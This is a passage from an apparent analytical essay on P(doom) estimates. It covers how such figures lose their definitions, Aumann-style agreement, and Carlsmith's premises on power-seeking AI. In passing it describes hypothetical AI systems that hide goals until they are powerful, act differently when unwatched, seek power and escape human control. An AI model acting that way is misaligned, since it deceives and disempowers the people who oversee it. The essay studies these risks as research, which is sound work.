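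Defenders reply that a forecast already includes what people are likely to do. Christiano confirmed that his figures took account of humanity's efforts to reduce the risk. One commenter under the essay guessed that, for almost anyone, the best and worst possible choices would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points of P(doom), too little to affect the answer. Another pointed out that people can be pessimistic about the result without giving up, just as the captain of a school football team playing top professionals should expect to lose but still try hard to win.

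This is a good reply for most individuals, and the football captain is right to keep the forecast separate from the effort. It is weaker for the people Nielsen was complaining about. Someone who runs a leading AI company can probably change the risk by far more than 0.01 points, and a government can change it by even more. By Anna's estimates, a legislature deciding whether to regulate is choosing between a 10% risk and a 50% risk. Its members need to compare those two risks, but "30%" gives them only the average.

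It is less clear whether the number makes people passive. Nielsen's evidence that it does is a series of conversations, and the forecaster whose own P(doom) rose to 80% had the opposite reaction.

### Why the definition gets lost

The obvious remedy is to say what the number refers to. In one sentence, a LessWrong commenter gives a figure for everyone dying within a generation of superintelligence and adds that other bad outcomes are also likely. The commenter finds fights over definitions "trite". Another commenter argues that a P(doom) of 50% is alarming whatever the speaker means by it, and that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no clearer.

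In a conversation, either person can ask which event and conditions a number refers to, but those details can be lost when someone else repeats it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a diagram of Christiano's whole breakdown, but its list of estimates gives only 46% for him, a few lines below Yudkowsky's figure of over 95%. Another public list rounds Christiano's figure to 50% and puts the details in a footnote. PauseAI's list gives Bensinger's two questions a single entry, labelled as the mean from 44 AI safety researchers.

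One public list gives an estimate of roughly 5–50% for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, dated May 2025. The figure comes from an interview published on LessWrong in 2011, and May 2025 is when somebody looked it up. The interviewer had asked about the consequences of "badly done AI". Legg replied that human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The list leaves out the event, the time span and his doubts.

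The people who compile these lists know about the problem. Grey and Segerie warn that definitions vary and that many experts give no time frame. PauseAI has a similar warning, as does *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that nonetheless puts everyone on one scale from 0% to 100%. But a general warning doesn't tell readers which question each person was answering, and notes with that information tend to disappear. One version of PauseAI's list included the note "Specifically means AI takeover" for Buterin's figure, and another included a note that the figure for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, was for the next 20 years. The current page has neither note, though it does give time spans for some of the dangers it includes for comparison, such as a year of weekly BASE jumping.

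Even careful people talking directly to each other can misunderstand which condition a probability refers to. In a comment on Christiano's breakdown, a reader put the risk at over 95% if AI governance was "non-existent or mostly ineffective". Christiano compared this with his own 50% for a world that made no effort, and thought he had found a real disagreement. The commenter then explained that they meant a world where people might try hard but their efforts would be insufficient. A very high figure is much less surprising under that condition, because it already assumes that the safeguards fail.

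News reports leave out even more. When Hubinger's estimate caused a public panic in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) kept his ten-year limit, but presented his position as one that influential figures had echoed for years. Its examples were Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk's "risk" of up to 20%, and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". It gave no date for any of the three. The article also quoted Christiano, who this time gave no number, but wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. Axios printed his condition along with his prediction, which is easier to do when there is no percentage to quote on its own.

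## What one number hides about the model behind it

Two researchers, Dana and Erik, may both give a 30% probability to the same event, with the same deadline and conditions, and still have disagreements to discuss. A famous theorem implies that rational people can settle a disagreement just by exchanging probabilities, but real conversations about P(doom) don't meet its assumptions. Even people who do meet them can agree on a number and miss an answer they could have worked out together.

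### Aumann's agreement theorem

A person's prior for an event is the probability they give it before seeing their own evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. If Dana and Erik trust each other, they can make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other their probabilities, without revealing any evidence.

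The proof uses averages. Suppose it is common knowledge that Dana gives the event a probability of 30%. Then she would give 30% in every situation consistent with her and Erik's common knowledge, so the event's average probability across those situations is 30%. If it were also common knowledge that Erik gives 40%, the average across the same situations would have to be 40%. With a shared prior there can be only one average, so the two probabilities must match.

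Aumann's example is a coin that could have any bias, with every bias equally likely at first. Dana tosses it once, sees heads, and gives a 2/3 chance that the next toss will be heads. Erik tosses it once, sees tails, and gives 1/3. When they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make the general point that someone else's opinion provides "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

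Asking for P(doom) would be a good way to settle disagreements if people argued like this, but Aumann himself noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities". He suggested that they might start from different priors, or that each might suspect the other of systematic errors. Both seem likely in arguments about AI, where people start with very different hunches about new technology and often think the other side is biased.

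### Agreement that misses the answer

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies how two people reach agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities. Dana states hers. Erik considers what she might have seen to make her say that, then revises his own probability and states it, and Dana does the same with his. If each of them could have seen only a finite number of different things, they eventually reach the same figure. But for any number of rounds, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round and then agree.

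The figure they agree on can be much worse than the one they would reach by showing each other their evidence. Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins. Dana sees only the first, Erik sees only the second, and the question is whether the coins differ. Dana's calculation is:

P(differ | first is heads) = P(second is tails) = 0.5

P(differ | first is tails) = P(second is heads) = 0.5

She says 50% whatever she sees, and so does Erik. They agree at once, and all of Aumann's conditions hold, but neither has learned anything. If they had told each other "heads" and "tails", both would have been certain that the coins differ. Their 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 however the coins land, while the pooled answer would have a perfect score of 0.

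People can agree on a probability without having pooled what they know. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this a false consensus, and the probability they agree on can be a confident one. In an example from *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011), two firms each know only whether they themselves are profitable, and want to know whether they are in the same position. If firms usually do well or badly together, both might say 80% whatever their own results. They would agree immediately, but one time in five their positions would differ, which they could have found out by comparing accounts.

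These examples work because neither piece of evidence helps answer the question without the other. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call such pieces complements. They proved that agreement does bring people close to the pooled answer when their evidence consists of substitutes, meaning roughly that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Readings from two thermometers in the same room are usually substitutes.

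People who exchange only probabilities may fail to combine what they know about an AI system. Suppose Dana knows which of two failures a new system is prone to, and Erik knows which of the two its developer has guarded against. Disaster follows if the developer guarded against the wrong one. Together they know enough to tell whether it will, but each alone might only be able to say 50%, and if they exchanged only those numbers, both would stay at 50%.

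Polemarchakis (2016), in *Rational Dialogs*, gives an example in which two people exchanging probabilities become certain of the truth if one of them speaks first, but settle on 50% if the other does. He also proves that almost any such exchange that ends in agreement could have come from two perfectly rational people, including one in which they repeatedly say 25% before jumping to 75%. Someone who sees only the probabilities therefore can't tell whether the speakers reasoned well.

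### Why exact numbers would usually be enough

Defenders of numbers have a good technical reply to the two-coin example. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such failures are rare. If you chose the underlying probabilities at random, the chance of hitting on one would be zero. Fair coins are a special case because heads and tails lead to the same figure. If each coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, Dana says 49% when she sees heads and 51% when she sees tails. When Erik hears "49%", he knows her coin shows heads and can compare it with his own to get the answer. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point with almost fair dice, where each face has a slightly different chance between 16.4% and 17.0%. A player who gives the exact probability that the two dice match therefore reveals their own roll.

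This works only with unrounded numbers. If Dana rounds to the nearest 5%, she says 50% either way, and Erik learns nothing from her answer. Nobody's P(doom) is precise enough for this. Paul Christiano's answer could double overnight, so its decimal places don't convey his evidence.

Rational people can reach agreement with much cruder messages. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two bits per message are enough, so Dana might say only whether her estimate is high, low or about what an outsider would expect. Dana and Erik had no trouble agreeing about the fair coins, but they agreed on the wrong thing.

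The listener also has to know the speaker's information structure, meaning everything the speaker might have seen and what probability the speaker would have reached in each case. Erik could decode "49%" only because he knew that Dana had looked at one coin with a known bias. Aaronson writes that messages are "useless" without this knowledge. The theorem also assumes the listener has it, and *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual reasons for such assumptions show at most that the assumptions are true, not that they are common knowledge.

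Nobody has a list of everything another researcher might have read, noticed in an experiment or heard from a colleague before settling on a P(doom), let alone the probability each item would have led to. The LessWrong reviewer says that when people try to infer someone's evidence from their credence, they tend to end up with "So your credence is now 70%, which implies ... umm ... I got nothing."

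It is just as hard to tell from a number whether two people's evidence overlaps. The same review describes a coin that lands either heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. Somebody tosses it twice, and two people each see one toss land heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Together, their evidence should make them 99% sure if they saw different tosses, but leave them at 90% if they saw the same one. If they exchange only their numbers, they reach about 94%, because neither knows which toss the other saw. Two alignment researchers who both say 90% have the same problem. Each should become more confident if they reached that number independently, but not if they both got it from reading the same essay.

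Aaronson uses an example to show how little human conversation resembles conversation between ideal reasoners. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. Most people in Alice's position would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. If both were ideal reasoners with a shared prior, she should expect him to move to 90% on average.

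### The same 30% for different reasons

One LessWrong commenter argues that a credence is only a summary statistic, like an average. If two people tell each other that their average is 7, they will probably think they agree, though one may have averaged 7 and 7 and the other 1 and 13. The commenter thinks this leaves them worse off, because before they spoke they at least knew they were ignorant of each other's data. Learning someone's average rules out infinitely many sets of numbers but leaves infinitely many others possible. The commenter doesn't object to comparing results in data science, where people can assume their models are broadly similar and will naturally ask about the data.

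Two people can give the same probability and still disagree after seeing the same new evidence, because the number leaves out how much evidence each started with. In Aumann's example of a coin with unknown bias, someone who has seen a single toss land heads gives a 2/3 chance of heads next time, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If both then see a tail, the first person's estimate drops to 50% and the second's only to 57%.

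For Dana and Erik the gap could be much larger. Dana mostly fears hidden goals: training might produce a system that wants something its developers didn't intend, and that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to. Erik mostly fears competition between laboratories. He expects companies to release systems with known flaws and hand over more and more decisions to them, because any company that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the two kinds of catastrophe can't both happen, and that each remedy in the table would remove four-fifths of the risk it addresses and leave the other unchanged. (Longer breakdowns of the risk, which multiply many steps together, have problems of their own.)

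| | Dana | Erik |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from hidden goals | 25% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from competition | 5% | 25% |
| P(doom) | 30% | 30% |
| P(doom) with a reliable test for hidden goals | 10% | 26% |
| P(doom) with a binding agreement between laboratories | 26% | 10% |

Dana would want researchers to plant hidden goals in models and see whether other teams can find them without being told what they are. If the teams kept failing, her P(doom) would rise. She would also want to know whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest nobody is watching. She would most like a law that stops companies from releasing powerful systems until outsiders have checked them for hidden goals.

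Erik would learn little from those experiments, because the systems in the future he fears may have no hidden goals. He would rather study whether companies cut their safety testing short when a rival announces a release, or run exercises in which teams play competing laboratories and decide whether to pause. He would favour shared limits on training, enforced by inspections, and perhaps an exemption from competition law so that companies could agree to slow down. He might oppose Dana's test if he thought it would make companies confident enough to go faster. She might support the agreement he wants, since a company in a hurry could skip her test.

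The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence will confer, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, rather than a system that escapes control. He therefore thinks that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Someone just as worried as Nielsen, but about systems escaping control, could think the same work is the best use of money there is. Nielsen also thinks that many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether because they find rogue AI implausible, which confuses the first row of the table with the third.

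Safety researchers as a group seem to have varied fears. Clarke and colleagues asked their 75 respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. On average, respondents rated all the scenarios roughly equally likely. This could mean that most respondents were undecided or that several groups each firmly expected something different, but either way no one scenario accounted for most of the risk.

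### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field surveyed experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to learn which beliefs separate the worried from the unworried. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey.

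Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. Field measured concern through these ratings rather than through P(doom), so the survey can show which beliefs tend to go together, but not whether people with the same P(doom) have different models behind it.

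Field found two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of these beliefs are about how AI works, so people in the two clusters disagree about that as well as about how much to worry.

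The camps overlap, though. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. Some people's fears fit neither camp well. One respondent thought the biggest misconception was that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". That respondent's worry is closer to Erik's than to Dana's.

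Field also found that many experts knew little about AI safety. Only 21% knew well or fairly well what instrumental convergence was, and 63% had at most heard of it. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had about 25 members at most, so 15% is only three or four people.

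Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlations don't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The passages were a more direct test, but they had little effect on people's views, and none that was statistically significant. However, a few minutes of reading does little to fill a gap in knowledge, and only 87 people got past the reading stage.

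The survey is a poor guide to how many AI experts belong to each camp, since only about 10% responded and people interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. It is a worse guide to disagreements within alignment research, because the sample included at most ten safety researchers. The nine average ratings that Field reports for them are all consistent with a group of seven.

### When a number starts the search for reasons

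A government that learned only that researchers were worried about existential risk wouldn't know whether to pay for Dana's test or negotiate Erik's agreement. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, later regretted taking part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it emphasised speculation about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a reasonable aim for a first survey. A common defence of asking for numbers is similar, that they show a disagreement exists, so people know to look for the reasons.

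Aumann's theorem gives this defence some support. If two people trust each other and still give clearly different figures for the same event, they have different priors, or one of them thinks the other has reasoned badly, or they haven't finished working out what each other's figures imply. Each of these is worth discussing. The figures have to be far apart, as Max Tegmark's and Dean Ball's were, because one person's answer can vary a lot from day to day.

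When the figures match, the theorem gives no such guarantee, and Dana and Erik would have no obvious reason to ask each other anything. The reasons behind a number can also stay hidden because nobody is there to ask about them. A number hides very little when a researcher volunteers it after explaining their reasons, but someone who types "30" into a compulsory box on a questionnaire may have equally good reasons and nowhere to put them.

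Asking for more numbers would help. If asked for their P(doom) given a reliable test for hidden goals, Dana would say 10% and Erik would say 26%, and they would see that they disagree. One LessWrong commenter finds estimates like these the most valuable, because they give the chance of a bad outcome under particular facts about misalignment and particular precautions. But to choose that question, somebody must already suspect that Dana and Erik differ over hidden goals, which nobody could tell from their two answers of 30%.

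## Splitting the argument into steps and multiplying

Dana and Erik would have found their disagreement quickly if each had listed the steps leading to the catastrophe they feared, with a probability for every step. This is the usual remedy for an opaque number. You list things that would all have to happen, give each a conditional probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. With three steps, the calculation is:

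P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The equation is always true. Mistakes come from putting the wrong probabilities into it or leaving out other routes to the same outcome.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity, with catastrophic results. He considered what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, persuasion and military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

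| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
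| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He slightly doubted the incentives to build APS systems because collections of specialised, non-APS systems might do most of the work people want done. He expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but was much less sure that this was true of a system that only behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems. Even if things went wrong, a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humanity permanently losing control. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about the final premise.

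Carlsmith gave these numbers voluntarily because he thought they would convey his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and help people disagree with him productively. He also warned that the premises were too vague for a prediction market and that readers should hold the figures "very lightly".

Small changes to the premises' probabilities compound when they are multiplied. Lowering every premise in Carlsmith's argument by ten points reduces the total to 1.6%, and raising every premise by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high figures for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

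In May 2022 he announced that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he now expected APS systems sooner, thought alignment was harder, or had less faith in people's ability to correct mistakes.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Carlsmith's invited reviewers received a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which described even rough probabilities as preferable to words like "plausible". The request was gentle, since reviewers could explain themselves at length and a few left a premise blank. Neel Nanda, who hates being asked for his P(doom), gave a probability for each of the six premises and put the overall risk at 9%.

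The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to above 77%, by Nate Soares of MIRI. Half were below 3%, and four were 12% or higher. A list of totals would have shown that much. The separate premises show why people disagreed, and sometimes that they disagreed at all:

| Premise | David Wallace | Anonymous reviewer | Daniel Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
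| APS systems are feasible | 10% | 90% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Permanent loss of power | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | no answer | 70% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 2% | 2% | 65% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the chance that humanity permanently loses power at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace mostly doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer thought this would almost certainly be possible but expected people to correct the systems before they did much damage. If APS systems become feasible, Wallace's figures imply a 17% chance that humanity permanently loses power, and the anonymous reviewer's imply less than 4%. News of an AI breakthrough should therefore alarm Wallace much more than the anonymous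 reviewer.

Rohin Shah gave no figure when he discussed p(doom) with Yudkowsky in 2021, but he put numbers on Carlsmith's premises in his Alignment Newsletter. He chose them before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, which protected him from anchoring, and got 3%. He then decided his number for the trillion-dollar premise was too low and moved to about 4%, adding that the difference from Carlsmith's 5% was tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty.

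Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. As of May 2023, the superforecasters' probabilities were higher than his for the first three premises, at 80%, 90% and 58%, and much lower for the last three, at 25%, 5% and 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%.

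Carlsmith moved only a little towards their estimates. The arguments in their written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he saw the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives nobody special authority. He also found it odd that they gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by then. He wasn't sure the difference in definitions was enough to explain the gap.

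### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump then passed the first four. By Silver's figures, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

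In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this example to argue that nobody should estimate probabilities this way. He thinks people don't revise their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened, and that they overlook other possible routes to the same result. In his view, people also prefer to give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

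The failure to revise can matter a great deal. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards fail, and the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Before you know which world you are in, each has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But if the first safeguard fails, you are probably in a careless world, so the chance that the second fails is 82%. If that fails too, the chance for the third is 89%. The correct calculation is

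0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365

or nearly three times as much. Few people would think of going as high as 89% for a safeguard that looked like a coin toss at the start.

"Fallacy" is a strong word for this. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry, *Multiple stage fallacy*, calls the fallacy "purported" and allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. According to the entry, his more likely mistake was to keep the last two stages at 50% even if Trump had passed the first four. In a Facebook discussion involving the blogger Jeff Kaufman, whose own step-by-step estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, a Good Judgment Project participant recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time, apparently without harm. But they were forecasting events a few months away and could learn from their mistakes.

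In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith. He points out that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith used six steps in his main argument and three in an appendix, and his 5% estimate lies between those two figures. Soares worries that the 5% came mostly from the method.

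He tested himself too. Using Carlsmith's three-step version, Soares quickly wrote down 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With all six steps he got 69%. He knew about the bias and still lost eight points by adding three steps. (Carlsmith's three-step version gave about 5%, like his longer one, but he had deliberately made the two consistent, so their agreement tells us little.)

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe depend on six things all happening, so that humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that depends on several things going well. As an example, he supposed that to survive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone might modestly give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

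Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. For instance, a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. This is a good reply, but it also applies to his own list. His 5% is a minimum for this kind of catastrophe, because the catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false, and the 22.5% is a minimum for survival for the same reason. Someone who accepts both calculations learns only that the risk is between 5% and 77.5%.

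Carlsmith acknowledged most of these dangers in the report itself, but he doesn't think using fewer premises solves them. Compressing an argument into a few premises, or going straight to the conclusion, can hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true. For example, a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, on New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, combines separate unlikely events, so you should multiply their probabilities. He thinks the skill is in finding the steps an argument actually has, and that the argument about AI has at least three: powerful AI arrives, alignment turns out to be hard, and people fail to deal with it. If a common cause links the steps, such as general incompetence, he would make it a separate premise.

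Soares thought an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage could probably go on to kill everyone, so that much damage would rarely happen without everyone dying. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering raising his 40% estimate for permanent loss of power. Raising that premise to 80% would double his total.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The same dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and reached a much lower estimate in five steps. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes and answers him in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

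Bulldog thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build superintelligent agents. He gives a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods then fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they are able to defeat humanity. His total is

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026

Bulldog doesn't find 2.6% reassuring. He calls it insane that the risk is so high and urges readers to consider working on alignment.

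He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because at each step he had explicitly assumed that the earlier protections had failed. He also pointed out that people can make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply at all. He argued that although a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, the failure of ordinary training doesn't make it close to certain that everybody dies.

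Harms replied that people who try to assume the earlier steps may still not adjust enough for them. If ordinary training fails, one likely reason is that alignment is hard, which would also make the sophisticated methods less likely to work. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 70% would bring Bulldog's total to 6%. Harms also listed routes that the five steps miss, such as a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, or people gradually giving up control to keep up with their competitors. Bulldog had separately put the risk from people misusing AI at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment.

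Splitting can also make a risk look too high. Harms imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. They have no particular information about a remote year like 2093, so a 99% chance of survival feels modest. But a 99% chance each year for a hundred years implies a 63% chance that everyone dies.

The steps gave Harms and Bulldog something definite to discuss, though neither proved the other's total wrong. When they talked, Harms learned that Bulldog's 10% chance of nobody building superintelligence covered the very distant future and included a global ban. Harms sees a ban as something to work for, so he thinks the chance of one shouldn't make the danger sound smaller. He traced their central disagreement to today's models. Bulldog thinks models like Claude are already aligned and worries that later ones will go wrong,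 whereas Harms thinks no existing model is aligned and that they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. They could have found this disagreement by discussing the same five steps without probabilities, though the figures showed which steps Bulldog was relying on most.

### Missing branches and unpacked events

Psychologists studied how lists affect probability estimates long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that lists the possible causes of a failure. Theirs was for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and several other causes, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how often each was to blame, and attributed 8% of failures to "all other problems".

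The researchers gave other participants the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Judging by the answers to the full tree, "all other problems" should have covered 47% of failures, but people gave it 14%. Professional mechanics also failed to allow for what was missing. In another test, splitting one branch into two led people to judge that cause more important.

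Carlsmith added only a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, such as one in which somebody builds APS systems out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He told Soares that he didn't think such cases made up most of the risk, and he may be right. But people who have just studied a detailed list tend to underestimate the probability of everything that isn't on it. Pessimists presumably do the same with ways of surviving that they haven't listed.

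Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. It says that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, and that the same event can seem more likely under a more detailed description. In their notation, the judged probability that A happens rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when you read its description. Unpacking A into examples usually brings more evidence to mind, so s(A) rises and so does A's judged probability. Students in one of their experiments put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

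This is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, in which detail makes an event seem less likely, because the two involve different kinds of detail. Heart disease and cancer are alternative ways to die a natural death, and listing more alternatives makes an event seem more likely. Carlsmith's premises must all be true, so adding more of them has the opposite effect. His list can also be read as six ways to avoid catastrophe, each with its own reasons, so support theory suggests that it makes survival seem more likely. Listing six ways for AI to destroy humanity, and asking about each, would probably raise the estimate of catastrophe. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about this effect, which is the reverse of the one Yudkowsky criticized.

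The structure alone can make an enormous difference. Suppose someone knows nothing about four events and gives each a 50% chance. If all four must happen for doom, the risk is 6%. If any one of them is enough, it is 94%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a mixture:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over the important decisions, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that nobody can correct goals that start out right but later prove harmful. The second half of the formula adds another route to doom, and setting all four probabilities to 50% now gives 19%.

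The two economists chose inputs that roughly reproduce well-known people's published P(doom) figures, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. They reach about 20% in two ways. One gives each of four steps a 50% chance, and the other gives a 100% chance that AI arrives, 30% that it takes over, 30% that it has the wrong goals and 50% that it can't be corrected. If someone settles on a total first and then builds a breakdown to match, the breakdown adds no evidence for the total.

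One way to look for a bias is to ask the same people for the overall probability directly. A health economist who posts as Froolow did this in an online survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. The survey had 42 respondents, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for steps adapted from Carlsmith's and also estimated the overall risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming somebody builds it.

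| | Overall estimate | Product of the steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Froolow's respondents | 23% | 19% |
| Those who considered themselves experts | 39% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 44% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.2% |

The product is lower than the overall estimate every time, as critics of the method would predict. Some of the gap is legitimate, because an overall estimate can include routes to the outcome that don't require every step. This doesn't explain the superforecasters' gap, since their 1% was for all six premises being true. But their 0.2% comes from multiplying group medians, which may differ from the product any individual would get. The comparison also can't show which column is more accurate.

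Froolow's survey did locate one disagreement precisely. Self-described experts and the full group answered most questions similarly, but the experts put the chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to permanently disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for the full group. Froolow concluded that people trying to persuade sceptics should spend less time arguing that alignment is hard, which most respondents already accepted, and more time explaining why a misaligned system would be hard to contain.

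### Uncertainty about the inputs

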